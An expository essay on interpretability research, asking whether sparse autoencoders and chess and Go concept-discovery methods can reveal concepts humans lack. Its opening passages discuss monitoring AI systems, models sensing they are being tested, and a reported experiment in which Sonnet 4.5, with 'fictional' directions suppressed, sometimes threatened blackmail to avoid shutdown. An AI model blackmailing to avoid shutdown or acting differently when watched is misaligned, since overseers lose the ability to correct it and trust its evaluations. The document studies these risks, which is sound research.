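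People would also have to define the dangerous event precisely enough for a computer to recognise it, which is possible for a particular token but hard for "deceives the user". Flagging decisions made for unfamiliar reasons avoids the need for a definition, but a highly capable system will often do harmless things for new reasons. If it did so in 1% of a million daily decisions, people would have to judge 10,000 alarms a day, which would require the understanding that the method was meant to replace.

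### Understanding only the systems near human level

People may not need to understand superhuman systems themselves. OpenAI's 2023 plan took this view, and it is supported by Olah's curve, which has interpretability working best around human level. People would first thoroughly check a roughly human-level AI researcher, while its concepts are still mostly ones they share. They would then rely on it to help with more capable systems, as patients rely on a doctor's qualifications when they can't check the diagnosis.

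Tools that describe a model's activations in words suit this step, since the concepts that matter most for trust are familiar. One is awareness of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 through 16 evaluations and looked for signs of this awareness in the descriptions of its activations. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test. The rate was 4% in 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work used for comparison.

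In an experiment by Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail in a staged scenario where doing so could keep it from being shut down. As the model read the scenario, the Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the directions for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An audit based only on behaviour would have passed the model. The lens revealed the problem in words everyone understands, so in this case better tools for present models make the later steps safer.

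One weak point is that the first system's abilities may be uneven, so it may already use concepts that its auditors don't have, for example in mathematics and perhaps in the research that people want to delegate. The other is the chain of handovers. If each system judges its successor correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten judgements in a chain of ten handovers are right is about 60%. A dishonest system near the start would make the later judgements worthless.

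People could test the helper by planting flaws in models and asking it to find them, as in the exercise with the fictitious Oxford study. They could do this even with models more capable than themselves, because they would know what they had planted. A helper that found every planted flaw would show that it can detect the kinds of flaw people can think of. If a flaw depended on a concept people lacked, they would have only the helper's report to rely on.

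## Whether a larger dictionary finds new kinds of concept or only rarer familiar ones

Researchers must find a machine concept before they can teach it to people or train a new word for it, and the obvious place to look is the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. People who see the remaining obstacle as engineering expect larger dictionaries to capture whatever smaller ones missed, including any concepts that people lack. Sceptics expect only rarer examples of familiar kinds, such as smaller towns and less famous chemists. So far larger dictionaries have mostly found these rarer examples, but most of the experiments started from concepts people already have and could hardly have found anything else.

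### Which known concepts got a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered things the model evidently knew. They gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet write a label for each. A human rater then judged whether any label named the concept as its most important part. A label about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, while one about mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass.

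Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32.

For a more careful test, the researchers used chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They picked concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings, and estimated how common each was by searching for the name in text similar to the SAE's training data. The method has flaws, since it counts the verb "lead" as the metal. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Features started to appear at roughly the same concept frequency in all four categories.

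For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature. That frequency was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of live features.

| Sonnet dictionary | Live features | Even chance of a feature at just under |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1.0 million | one in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | one in 2.7 million tokens |
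| 34 million | about 12 million | one in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower because so many of its features are dead. When the researchers rescaled the results by the number of live features, the three curves nearly coincided. Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept therefore depends on the product pN, where p is the concept's frequency and N is the number of live features. A concept that appears once in five million tokens has a pN of about 0.2 in the smallest dictionary, 0.5 in the middle one and 2.3 in the largest, so the smallest probably lacks a feature for it and the largest probably has one.

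Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, the observation that in many collections the nth most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common. If a dictionary with N live features covers roughly the N most common concepts, then doubling N halves the frequency of the rarest concept it covers.

Training minimises the average error over all tokens, so a feature that removes one unit of error on one token in a million lowers that average ten times as much as a feature that removes 100 units on one token in a billion. The loss has no term for how much a concept matters to the model's hardest reasoning.

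### What one rare concept costs

By the rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features for an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times the 11.7 million in the largest Sonnet dictionary.

If an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the training data must also grow 85-fold, so compute grows 85 × 85, or about 7,200-fold. This is probably near the upper end. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth in training data on GPT-4, which gives about 1,500-fold, though they expect that trend to break down in very large dictionaries. The 7,200 figure also assumes that 65% of features would still die. If only 7% did, as in the GPT-4 dictionary, the total number of features would need to grow 32-fold, and compute about 2,700-fold.

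The model can still use a concept that has no feature of its own, and the reconstruction can still represent it by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Some of the missing boroughs may be represented this way. A machine concept could also be represented as a combination of familiar features, and an investigator who read their labels one at a time would see nothing unusual.

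The frequency rule, like the scaling laws, doesn't measure how unfamiliar a concept is to people. If a model used an unfamiliar concept about once every thousand tokens, even the smallest Sonnet dictionary should have a feature for it. The study can't show whether such features exist, because it checked only concepts from lists that people had written.

### New to the dictionary and new to people

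Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one, and eleven more specific ones in the largest, an example of feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features, with nothing related nearby in the smallest.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a method they call stitching to separate the two kinds of growth. They add one feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and check the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which is now counted twice. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they mostly relied on cosine similarity, which is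 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2 small, they counted a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3, and that dictionary was considerably worse at reconstructing activations where the "make sure" feature was active.

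This supports the engineering view in one respect, because it shows that enlarging the dictionary adds information and doesn't just divide up what was already there. But every English speaker knows the phrase "make sure". Leask and colleagues use "novel" to mean new to the dictionary, and they didn't test whether anything was new to people.

A larger dictionary can also grow by adding combinations of concepts that a smaller one already represents, which adds neither new kinds of concept nor rarer familiar ones. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length 1. A small dictionary can learn those six, so a blue square activates two features at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination. The direction for "blue square" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, so its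 length is √2, and a single feature gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the nine combinations. A thousand adjectives and ten thousand nouns make ten million pairs, almost as many as there are live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary, so a dictionary could keep growing for a long time by adding only combinations.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, where chance is 20%.

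Something similar might help with machine concepts. If a feature that no label fits broke into four familiar parts, a person could start with those parts when trying to understand it. But the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and a list of parts can leave out what matters about the whole. For example, Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so little in Einstein's list besides the letter E distinguishes the two.

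Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose whichever size suits their task. They studied only two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries was as large as Sonnet's.

### What stays unexplained

If larger dictionaries eventually captured everything, it would matter less how they divided it up. But Gao and colleagues had found an error term that didn't shrink as their dictionaries grew. To find out what it consisted of, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of a model's activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

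They fitted a matrix B that predicts each token's error, x − x̂, as well as possible from x alone. They call the predicted part Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. As a share of the variance in the activations, the nonlinear part is

1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where R² is the share of the variance in x that the sum x̂ + Bx explains.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" reports that about half of a dictionary's reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the model's activations. Larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, at a given sparsity, larger dictionaries reduced only the linearly predictable part of the error, while the rest stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude.

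A concept that is an ordinary direction but too rare to have a feature yet would therefore probably be in the linear part of the SAE's error, and a larger dictionary should eventually find it. The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer such concepts. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features. The nonlinear part isn't just noise, though, since it harms the model's predictions in proportion to its size, and they could shrink it somewhat by using the output of SAEs from earlier layers.

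The "less interpretable" result is ambiguous here, because unstructured activity, human concepts stored in a shape that SAEs can't represent, and machine concepts would all produce it.

An SAE assumes that concepts are directions and that few are active at a time, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi pointed out. It also processes each token separately and, in its standard form, reads activations from one place in the network. A concept that consists of a relation between two others might not fit these constraints.

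These assumptions are about a concept's form, not its subject. An SAE suits a machine concept that is a sparse direction as well as it suits "Golden Gate Bridge", and many human concepts may not suit it at all. So the assumptions give no reason to expect that the concepts a dictionary misses are mainly ones unfamiliar to humans.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If a dictionary listed the concepts a model uses, a second dictionary trained the same way should list the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty shared more features than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, even at the same level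 of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

A 2024 forum critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, raised a related doubt about Sonnet. It compared 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest dictionary with those listed from the largest, and found counterparts for only seven. Features for phishing, political revolution and betrayal were among those without one. It raised the concern that even if one feature in Claude would solve AI alignment, finding it might depend on the luck of the training run. This is weaker evidence than Paulo and Belrose's, because Anthropic never presented the lists as complete, and a commenter was 80% confident that at least some of the missing counterparts existed in the larger dictionary.

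The disagreement between dictionaries makes it harder to recognise a machine concept. A sensible way to check whether a strange feature is real or an accident of training is to look for it in a second dictionary. With an overlap of 30%, most features fail that check, whether they are strange or not.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one would appear in an independently trained SAE. The features that reappeared contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Those that didn't had little effect individually, and most were rare ones that responded to the surface form of the text. This is reassuring about familiar behaviour, but less so about a machine concept that the model needs only occasionally. Such a concept would also be rare, so someone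 who kept only the stable features might discard it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also explain how unstable features can reflect something real. Suppose a model stores a concept in a plane instead of along a line. One SAE might cover the plane with four features that point north, east, south and west, and another might use northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. Each feature in the first dictionary is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the second, a cosine similarity of 0.71, although both dictionaries describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in an artificial model whose true features they knew, separately trained SAEs could recover the right subspace and still disagree on the individual features. Tests of whether a strange feature is real should therefore compare the subspaces that groups of features cover, as well as individual features.

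### Where human concepts come in

People choose the text that an SAE learns from. Templeton and colleagues used text similar to Sonnet's own training data and included no images or chat transcripts. A commenter on the forum critique described training an SAE only on chess data and getting only chess features.

Training an SAE on well-chosen text could greatly reduce the dictionary size needed to find rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the threshold depends on a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the SAE's, because the two datasets were so alike. Suppose it depends on the SAE's data, and a concept appears once in a billion tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of research-level proofs. A dictionary trained on the proofs would need only about 10,000 live features to have an even chance of including the concept. The same approach would work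 for a machine concept if someone could guess which text brings it out. The model's own attempts at problems that people can't solve would be a better guess than web pages.

Researchers have to search a trained SAE because nobody can read millions of features. Templeton and colleagues' main method was to write a prompt about a topic and see which features were most active. When this returned too many features for grammar and punctuation, they compared several prompts on the topic with others that weren't and kept the features that distinguished the two sets. They also looked at the neighbours of features they had already found interesting. All of these methods require a researcher to start from a concept.

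Their remaining method doesn't need one. They estimated how much each active feature pushed Sonnet towards one possible next word and away from another. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", they compared Sacramento, the correct answer, with Albany. The features with the largest effects included ones for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Searching by activation would have been a poor way to find them, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

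Searching by effect suits machine concepts better than the other methods, since a researcher can measure how much a feature changes an answer without knowing what the feature represents. A machine concept would appear as a feature with a large effect and no obvious theme in the passages that activate it, but so would Lewis Smith's loop counter. Templeton and colleagues also say that the Kobe Bryant example was somewhat cherry-picked. With other prompts or comparison words, the method sometimes returned features that related to trivia questions in general or simply reflected the input.

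A feature's label tends to fit its strongest activations better than its weak ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge. Weaker ones are on other bridges and monuments, and still weaker ones are on text with no clear connection. The forum critique points out that, by Anthropic's scoring, a typical passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and it estimates by eye from a graph that the name fits less than 10% of activations. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model. They suggest several reasons why the weak ones fit less well, including flaws in the dictionary, overlap between features, and a label that slightly misstates what the feature does.

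Labeling a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly is a small problem for familiar concepts, but it could completely hide a concept people have never singled out. Suppose Sonnet had a feature for some unnamed property of structures, and famous suspension bridges had more of that property than anything else. The top passages would all be about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature would be labeled as the bridge. The scattered weaker activations would be the only sign that the concept is broader, and they would look like noise. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made Sonnet claim to be the bridge, but that tests only very strong activation, so the same test would confirm the wrong label here.

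### Scores that reward what is easy to describe

Labelling scores measure only whether a short description fits a feature, so simple features can produce a high average whether or not the model uses them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, where they trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing.

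They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they compared SAEs for the trained model with SAEs for copies with random weights. In one version they also randomised the embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random embedding every time a token appeared, so no word had a consistent meaning. They then sampled 100 features per SAE, had a 70-billion-weight Llama model label them, and scored the labels with the fuzzing test.

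The control scored about as well as guessing, as it should. But in the larger models, labels for random networks scored about as well as labels for trained ones, and several measures of reconstruction were also similar. The test separated random from trained networks better in the smallest models, as Bricken and colleagues had found with their one-layer network.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure an SAE finds in an untrained network comes from the text itself. Any particular word is absent from most text, so the input is already a mixture of sparse features. We can write it as x = Dz, where z holds the strengths of the features and D their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same sparse features along new directions, so an SAE can still find them.

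Most of what it finds is simple. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took each feature's most active passages and worked out the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. They then calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

which is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, where features are more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Trained and random networks do differ, then, but the labelling score doesn't show it. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't mean SAEs find nothing of value in trained models, and they cite work on chess models in which SAEs recovered far more from trained networks than from random ones.

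The result also weakens one argument that capable models stay interpretable. Scores rose with model size for the random networks as well as the trained ones, so the rise alone is not evidence about the concepts that models learn.

Labelling scores are a poor filter for finding new kinds of concept. A feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous" scores well, even in a random network. A machine concept scores poorly unless a familiar phrase happens to match it, so a team that discards low-scoring features as defective will discard it too.

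The 2026 argument in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* helps to explain how this came about. Researchers describe a good feature as monosemantic, meaning that it has a single meaning, but they use five different tests of this:

- The feature responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language fits it.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
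- It can't be split into smaller parts.

A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. On this argument, only two conditions define monosemanticity. The feature must correspond to one variable that affects the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the researcher's chosen level of detail. A feature can have a single meaning without having a short description, though a short description makes it easier for people to understand.

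A machine concept could meet both conditions and still have no short description. By contrast, the "serendipitous" feature in a random network is easy to describe but plays no part in any learned computation. The second condition also makes feature splitting less of a problem. One feature for San Francisco may be the right unit for someone studying how a model handles geography, while eleven may be right for someone studying its knowledge of the city. If so, the right dictionary size depends partly on how much detail the researcher wants.

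### A method that needs no list

Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that training one, unlike building a probe, requires no list of concepts. An SAE is trained only on activations, and its loss uses no verbal labels. If a human concept and a machine concept were equally common, took the same form in the activations, and reduced the reconstruction error by the same amount, training would not favour the human one.

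Templeton and colleagues found features for groupings that nobody had specified in advance. While looking for features that respond to code, they found one that was active on a misspelled variable name. They first wondered whether it detected typing errors, but it wasn't active on typos in English prose. It responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, and to division by zero and invalid inputs. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Sonnet predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault weren't there. Another feature responded to the name of any function that adds numbers, even one that adds only by calling a second function. Both groupings are easy to explain, but the researchers arrived at the explanations by testing the features.

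A dictionary trained on text can also have features that respond to other kinds of data. The feature for security vulnerabilities in code responded to images of people getting past security measures, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to images too. This is encouraging if the text that would best reveal a machine concept isn't available.

The reply holds for the step in which the SAE learns its directions, within the limits set by the text and the assumed form. It doesn't cover the later steps, in which researchers search the dictionary with prompts about known topics, label directions with existing words and rank them by how well the labels fit. A dictionary could contain many machine concepts, and researchers following these steps could miss them all.

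Researchers could instead start from the features that have no good label, but checking them all by hand would take very long. If a tenth of the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary have poor labels, and a specialist needs ten minutes for each, the work would take 200,000 hours, or about a century for one person. If researchers first ranked the features by their effect on the model's answers to hard problems, the specialist could check the top thousand in about a month. Those thousand would include loop counters, badly learned features and perhaps some machine concepts, and ten minutes might not be enough to tell them apart.

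## What has been learned from inside systems that outperform people

A dictionary of a language model's features gives researchers little idea where to look for a machine concept. A system that beats the best people at a task is a better place to search, because its advantage may come partly from concepts those people lack. Researchers can also use such systems to test whether concepts stay readable above the level of the best people, which they could not learn from the results on Claude 3 Sonnet.

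Most of the evidence comes from board games. Players have written down centuries of chess theory, so researchers know roughly which concepts people have and can use ratings to see whether new knowledge improves play.

People can learn from such a program by replaying its games and copying its moves. Researchers can also study its activations and find something that the moves alone would not have taught, and only this second kind of learning is evidence about what interpretability can do.

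### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero has a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses the network repeatedly to look ahead, then picks a move. The network starts with random weights and learns only from games the program plays against itself. It has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, or 256 for each square of the board.

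In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Researchers had already found readable concepts in other networks, but those had learned from human data and did not outperform people. McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took harder concepts, such as mobility and king safety, from the conventional chess engine Stockfish, and wrote 116 more for features like forks, pins and pawn structure.

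For each concept, they fitted linear probes to the activations at every layer and at many stages of training. They also fitted probes to the raw board, to see how much of a concept was easy to read before the network processed it, and to random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything.

The probes predicted many concepts better from the activations than from the raw board, so the network had learned to compute information about them. Many of these concepts appeared at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing quickly. At first its evaluations depended mostly on material (which pieces each side has). King safety and mobility became important later. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also reports that a method that did not start from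 human concepts found several factors in the activations that people could interpret.

This is good evidence that a system's task can determine its concepts. The language models that Wu and Khosla compared had all learned from human writing, which could explain why they resembled one another, but AlphaZero did not learn from human data. However, chess may be an easy case. The goal is to trap the king, so any strong player has a reason to care about king safety, and fewer things matter in chess than in the outside world.

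McGrath and colleagues had to supply the list of concepts, so the probes don't show what else the network has learned. They also warn that a probe measures correlation, so the network might contain information about pins without using it. The probes' predictions were also incomplete, which may be due to noise or to a difference between AlphaZero's version of a concept and the human one. Hewitt and colleagues suspect a similar difference for the sentiment neuron.

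### Getting concepts out of the search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. They call this M − H, where M is machine knowledge and H is human knowledge. The idea is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's machine concepts but broader, because it includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

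"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" assumes that a concept is a direction in the activations of one layer. Finding that direction with a probe would require labelled examples, so the paper instead uses the contrast between the lines of play in AlphaZero's search. From any position, the search explores many continuations and prefers one, which presumably has more of something AlphaZero's evaluation favours or less of something it penalizes.

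Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a line that the search rated as worse. Schut and colleagues look for the direction v that solves

minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Minimising the sum favours a direction that uses few activations. The inequality needs a margin, because otherwise an all-zero v would satisfy it.

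Suppose a layer had only two activations. At two successive steps they are (3, 2) and (5, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and (1, 2) along the worse line, so the differences are (2, 1) and (4, −1). With a required margin of 1, the solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (0.5, 0), whose dot products with the differences are 1 and 2. The method therefore attributes the choice to the first activation, which is higher in the preferred line at both steps. The second activation is higher at one step and lower at the other, so it can't explain the choice. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

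Many directions are consistent with a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off a move or two later. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. The method therefore focuses on what AlphaZero learned late in training, when it was already very strong.

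To choose the layers, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. They took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The differences are only about 5% and 3%, and the count is at best a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

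### Two filters

Each direction came from the search in a single position, so many of them would be familiar concepts or flukes. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to a weaker network. Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call prototypes, in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a worse one at every step. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions.

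The student learned to match the move probabilities of AlphaZero's final version on some prototypes, then was tested on prototypes it had not seen. It improved much more than another student that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to their rule for choosing a student, so the removed concepts weren't necessarily impossible to teach.

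The second filter tested novelty. It asked how well a concept's direction could be rebuilt from the main directions in the activations for each set of games:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this value was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Together, the two filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

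The novelty score compares games, so it doesn't measure what players understand. A plan that every grandmaster understands but seldom gets the chance to play could count as new, and a pattern that runs through human games unnoticed could count as old.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They were not told which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

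| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but that mix of results is hard to reconcile with an error much below 0.3. Even at 0.3, the gain would be almost three standard errors from zero, so it is probably real.

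It is less clear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and list several other possible causes, including differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect surprising moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters routinely look for moves that aren't obvious.

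The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the student networks, some of which studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. If other grandmasters had studied random positions and improved as much, the concept directions would have added nothing. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which are outputs. AlphaZero's internals were used to group the positions, and nobody has tested how much that grouping helped people.

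In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so the extra bishop move is not wasted. AlphaZero can later give up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. White would be lost after this trade if the black pawn had not advanced, but instead White is better.

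Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster was surprised to see these ideas combined in such a position. Going by the published descriptions, this looks more like unfamiliar reasoning with familiar concepts than a new concept. Schut and colleagues warn, however, that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, and that their own may miss some of the depth. They also concede that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another from the same concept. If AlphaZero has a concept here that people lack, the concept is whatever makes the program treat the two positions as alike.

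### What the first filter hides

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) concluded that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people lack but that is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The results support this for some of the concepts that the grandmasters studied, but they can't support it for AlphaZero's knowledge in general, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples.

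Suppose a program has 1,000 candidate concepts, 200 of which people could never learn. Concepts that are hard for people are probably also harder to teach to a weak network, so suppose the filters pass 2% of the learnable concepts and 0.5% of the others. That leaves 16 learnable concepts and one that people could never learn. Even a perfect study of these 17 would suggest that 6% of the program's concepts are beyond people, when the true share is 20%. These numbers are invented, but any filter that favours learnable concepts will make the share beyond people look smaller than it is.

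The filter might let some alien concepts through, since the student is an earlier copy of the same program and could learn things that people can't. The five concepts on which nobody improved could be examples, but the evidence is very weak. Each grandmaster studied a different set, so every concept had only one learner, who saw four puzzles before studying and about four afterwards. A hard puzzle or a bad day could explain any of the failures. Schut and colleagues also searched only for concepts that are sparse directions, so they would have missed any that take another form.

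A study of alien concepts would have to include the ones that Schut and colleagues discarded because the student network failed to learn them. Researchers could take those that clearly improve AlphaZero's play and teach them to several grandmasters, with more time and better lessons. Schut and colleagues suggest some of these improvements, such as a larger study and letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds.

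### A dictionary for a chess network

Schut and colleagues built a direction for one decision at a time. The alternative is to train a dictionary for the whole network, as researchers do with language models. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Its newer versions are transformers that play at grandmaster level even without search.

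Lin and colleagues used transcoders for the MLP blocks and a similar sparse replacement for attention. Each feature of the attention replacement shows which squares its information came from. This fills the gap that frozen attention left in the circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the replacements on 800 million tokens, a tenth as many as Google DeepMind used for one of its Gemma 2 dictionaries.

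Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to above 2100, found the transcoder features fairly readable. They scored how consistently each feature or neuron responded on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and single neurons 2.05. Lin and colleagues also wrote exact rules for some features and counted how often each feature agreed with its rule. A feature for the opponent's knight matched its rule perfectly.

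The match was looser for tactics. One feature seemed to follow the rule of marking squares where the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. The rule held for 67% of the feature's activations, but the feature responded to only 10% of the cases the rule covered. Lin and colleagues attribute the 10% figure to feature splitting, in which their rule covers a broader idea than any one feature. That is reasonable, but a feature for a slightly different concept that people have no name for would also give figures like these.

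In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave another move 35.8%. By suppressing features and watching the effects, they traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration involving one of White's pawns. The move probabilities alone would not have revealed this cause. The finding explains the program's behaviour but adds nothing to human knowledge of chess, since any competent player can see the checkmate.

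Lin and colleagues describe extracting new chess knowledge as a future possibility. Their method may make such knowledge harder to find, because they trained the dictionary on games between people on the website Lichess, where concepts that matter mainly in machine play would be rare.

### Go players learned from the moves

Go is a harder test because Go programs have influenced human play so much. In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan wrote that players had changed their views about corner openings, and that the programs' estimates of who was winning had made games easier to review. But he knew of no new knowledge about Go that had come from looking inside the programs, despite some research on visualising them. He couldn't tell whether this was because nobody had tried very hard.

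Research since then has mostly strengthened the first half of this observation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, welcoming a 2023 study that found human play had improved because of the creative moves of superhuman programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) cites earlier studies of how training with AI affected professionals, how their decisions changed after AlphaGo, and how openings have changed over centuries. These studies concern learning from moves and evaluations, which doesn't require access to activations.

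Some researchers have looked for human concepts inside Go networks. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used 10,000 games with written comments to fit linear probes for Go terms such as "ladder" and "wall". Simple board patterns were easiest to find in early layers, while the terms from the comments were easiest to find in later layers. Like the study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues, this work shows that the networks encode human concepts, but its method can't find concepts that humans don't already have.

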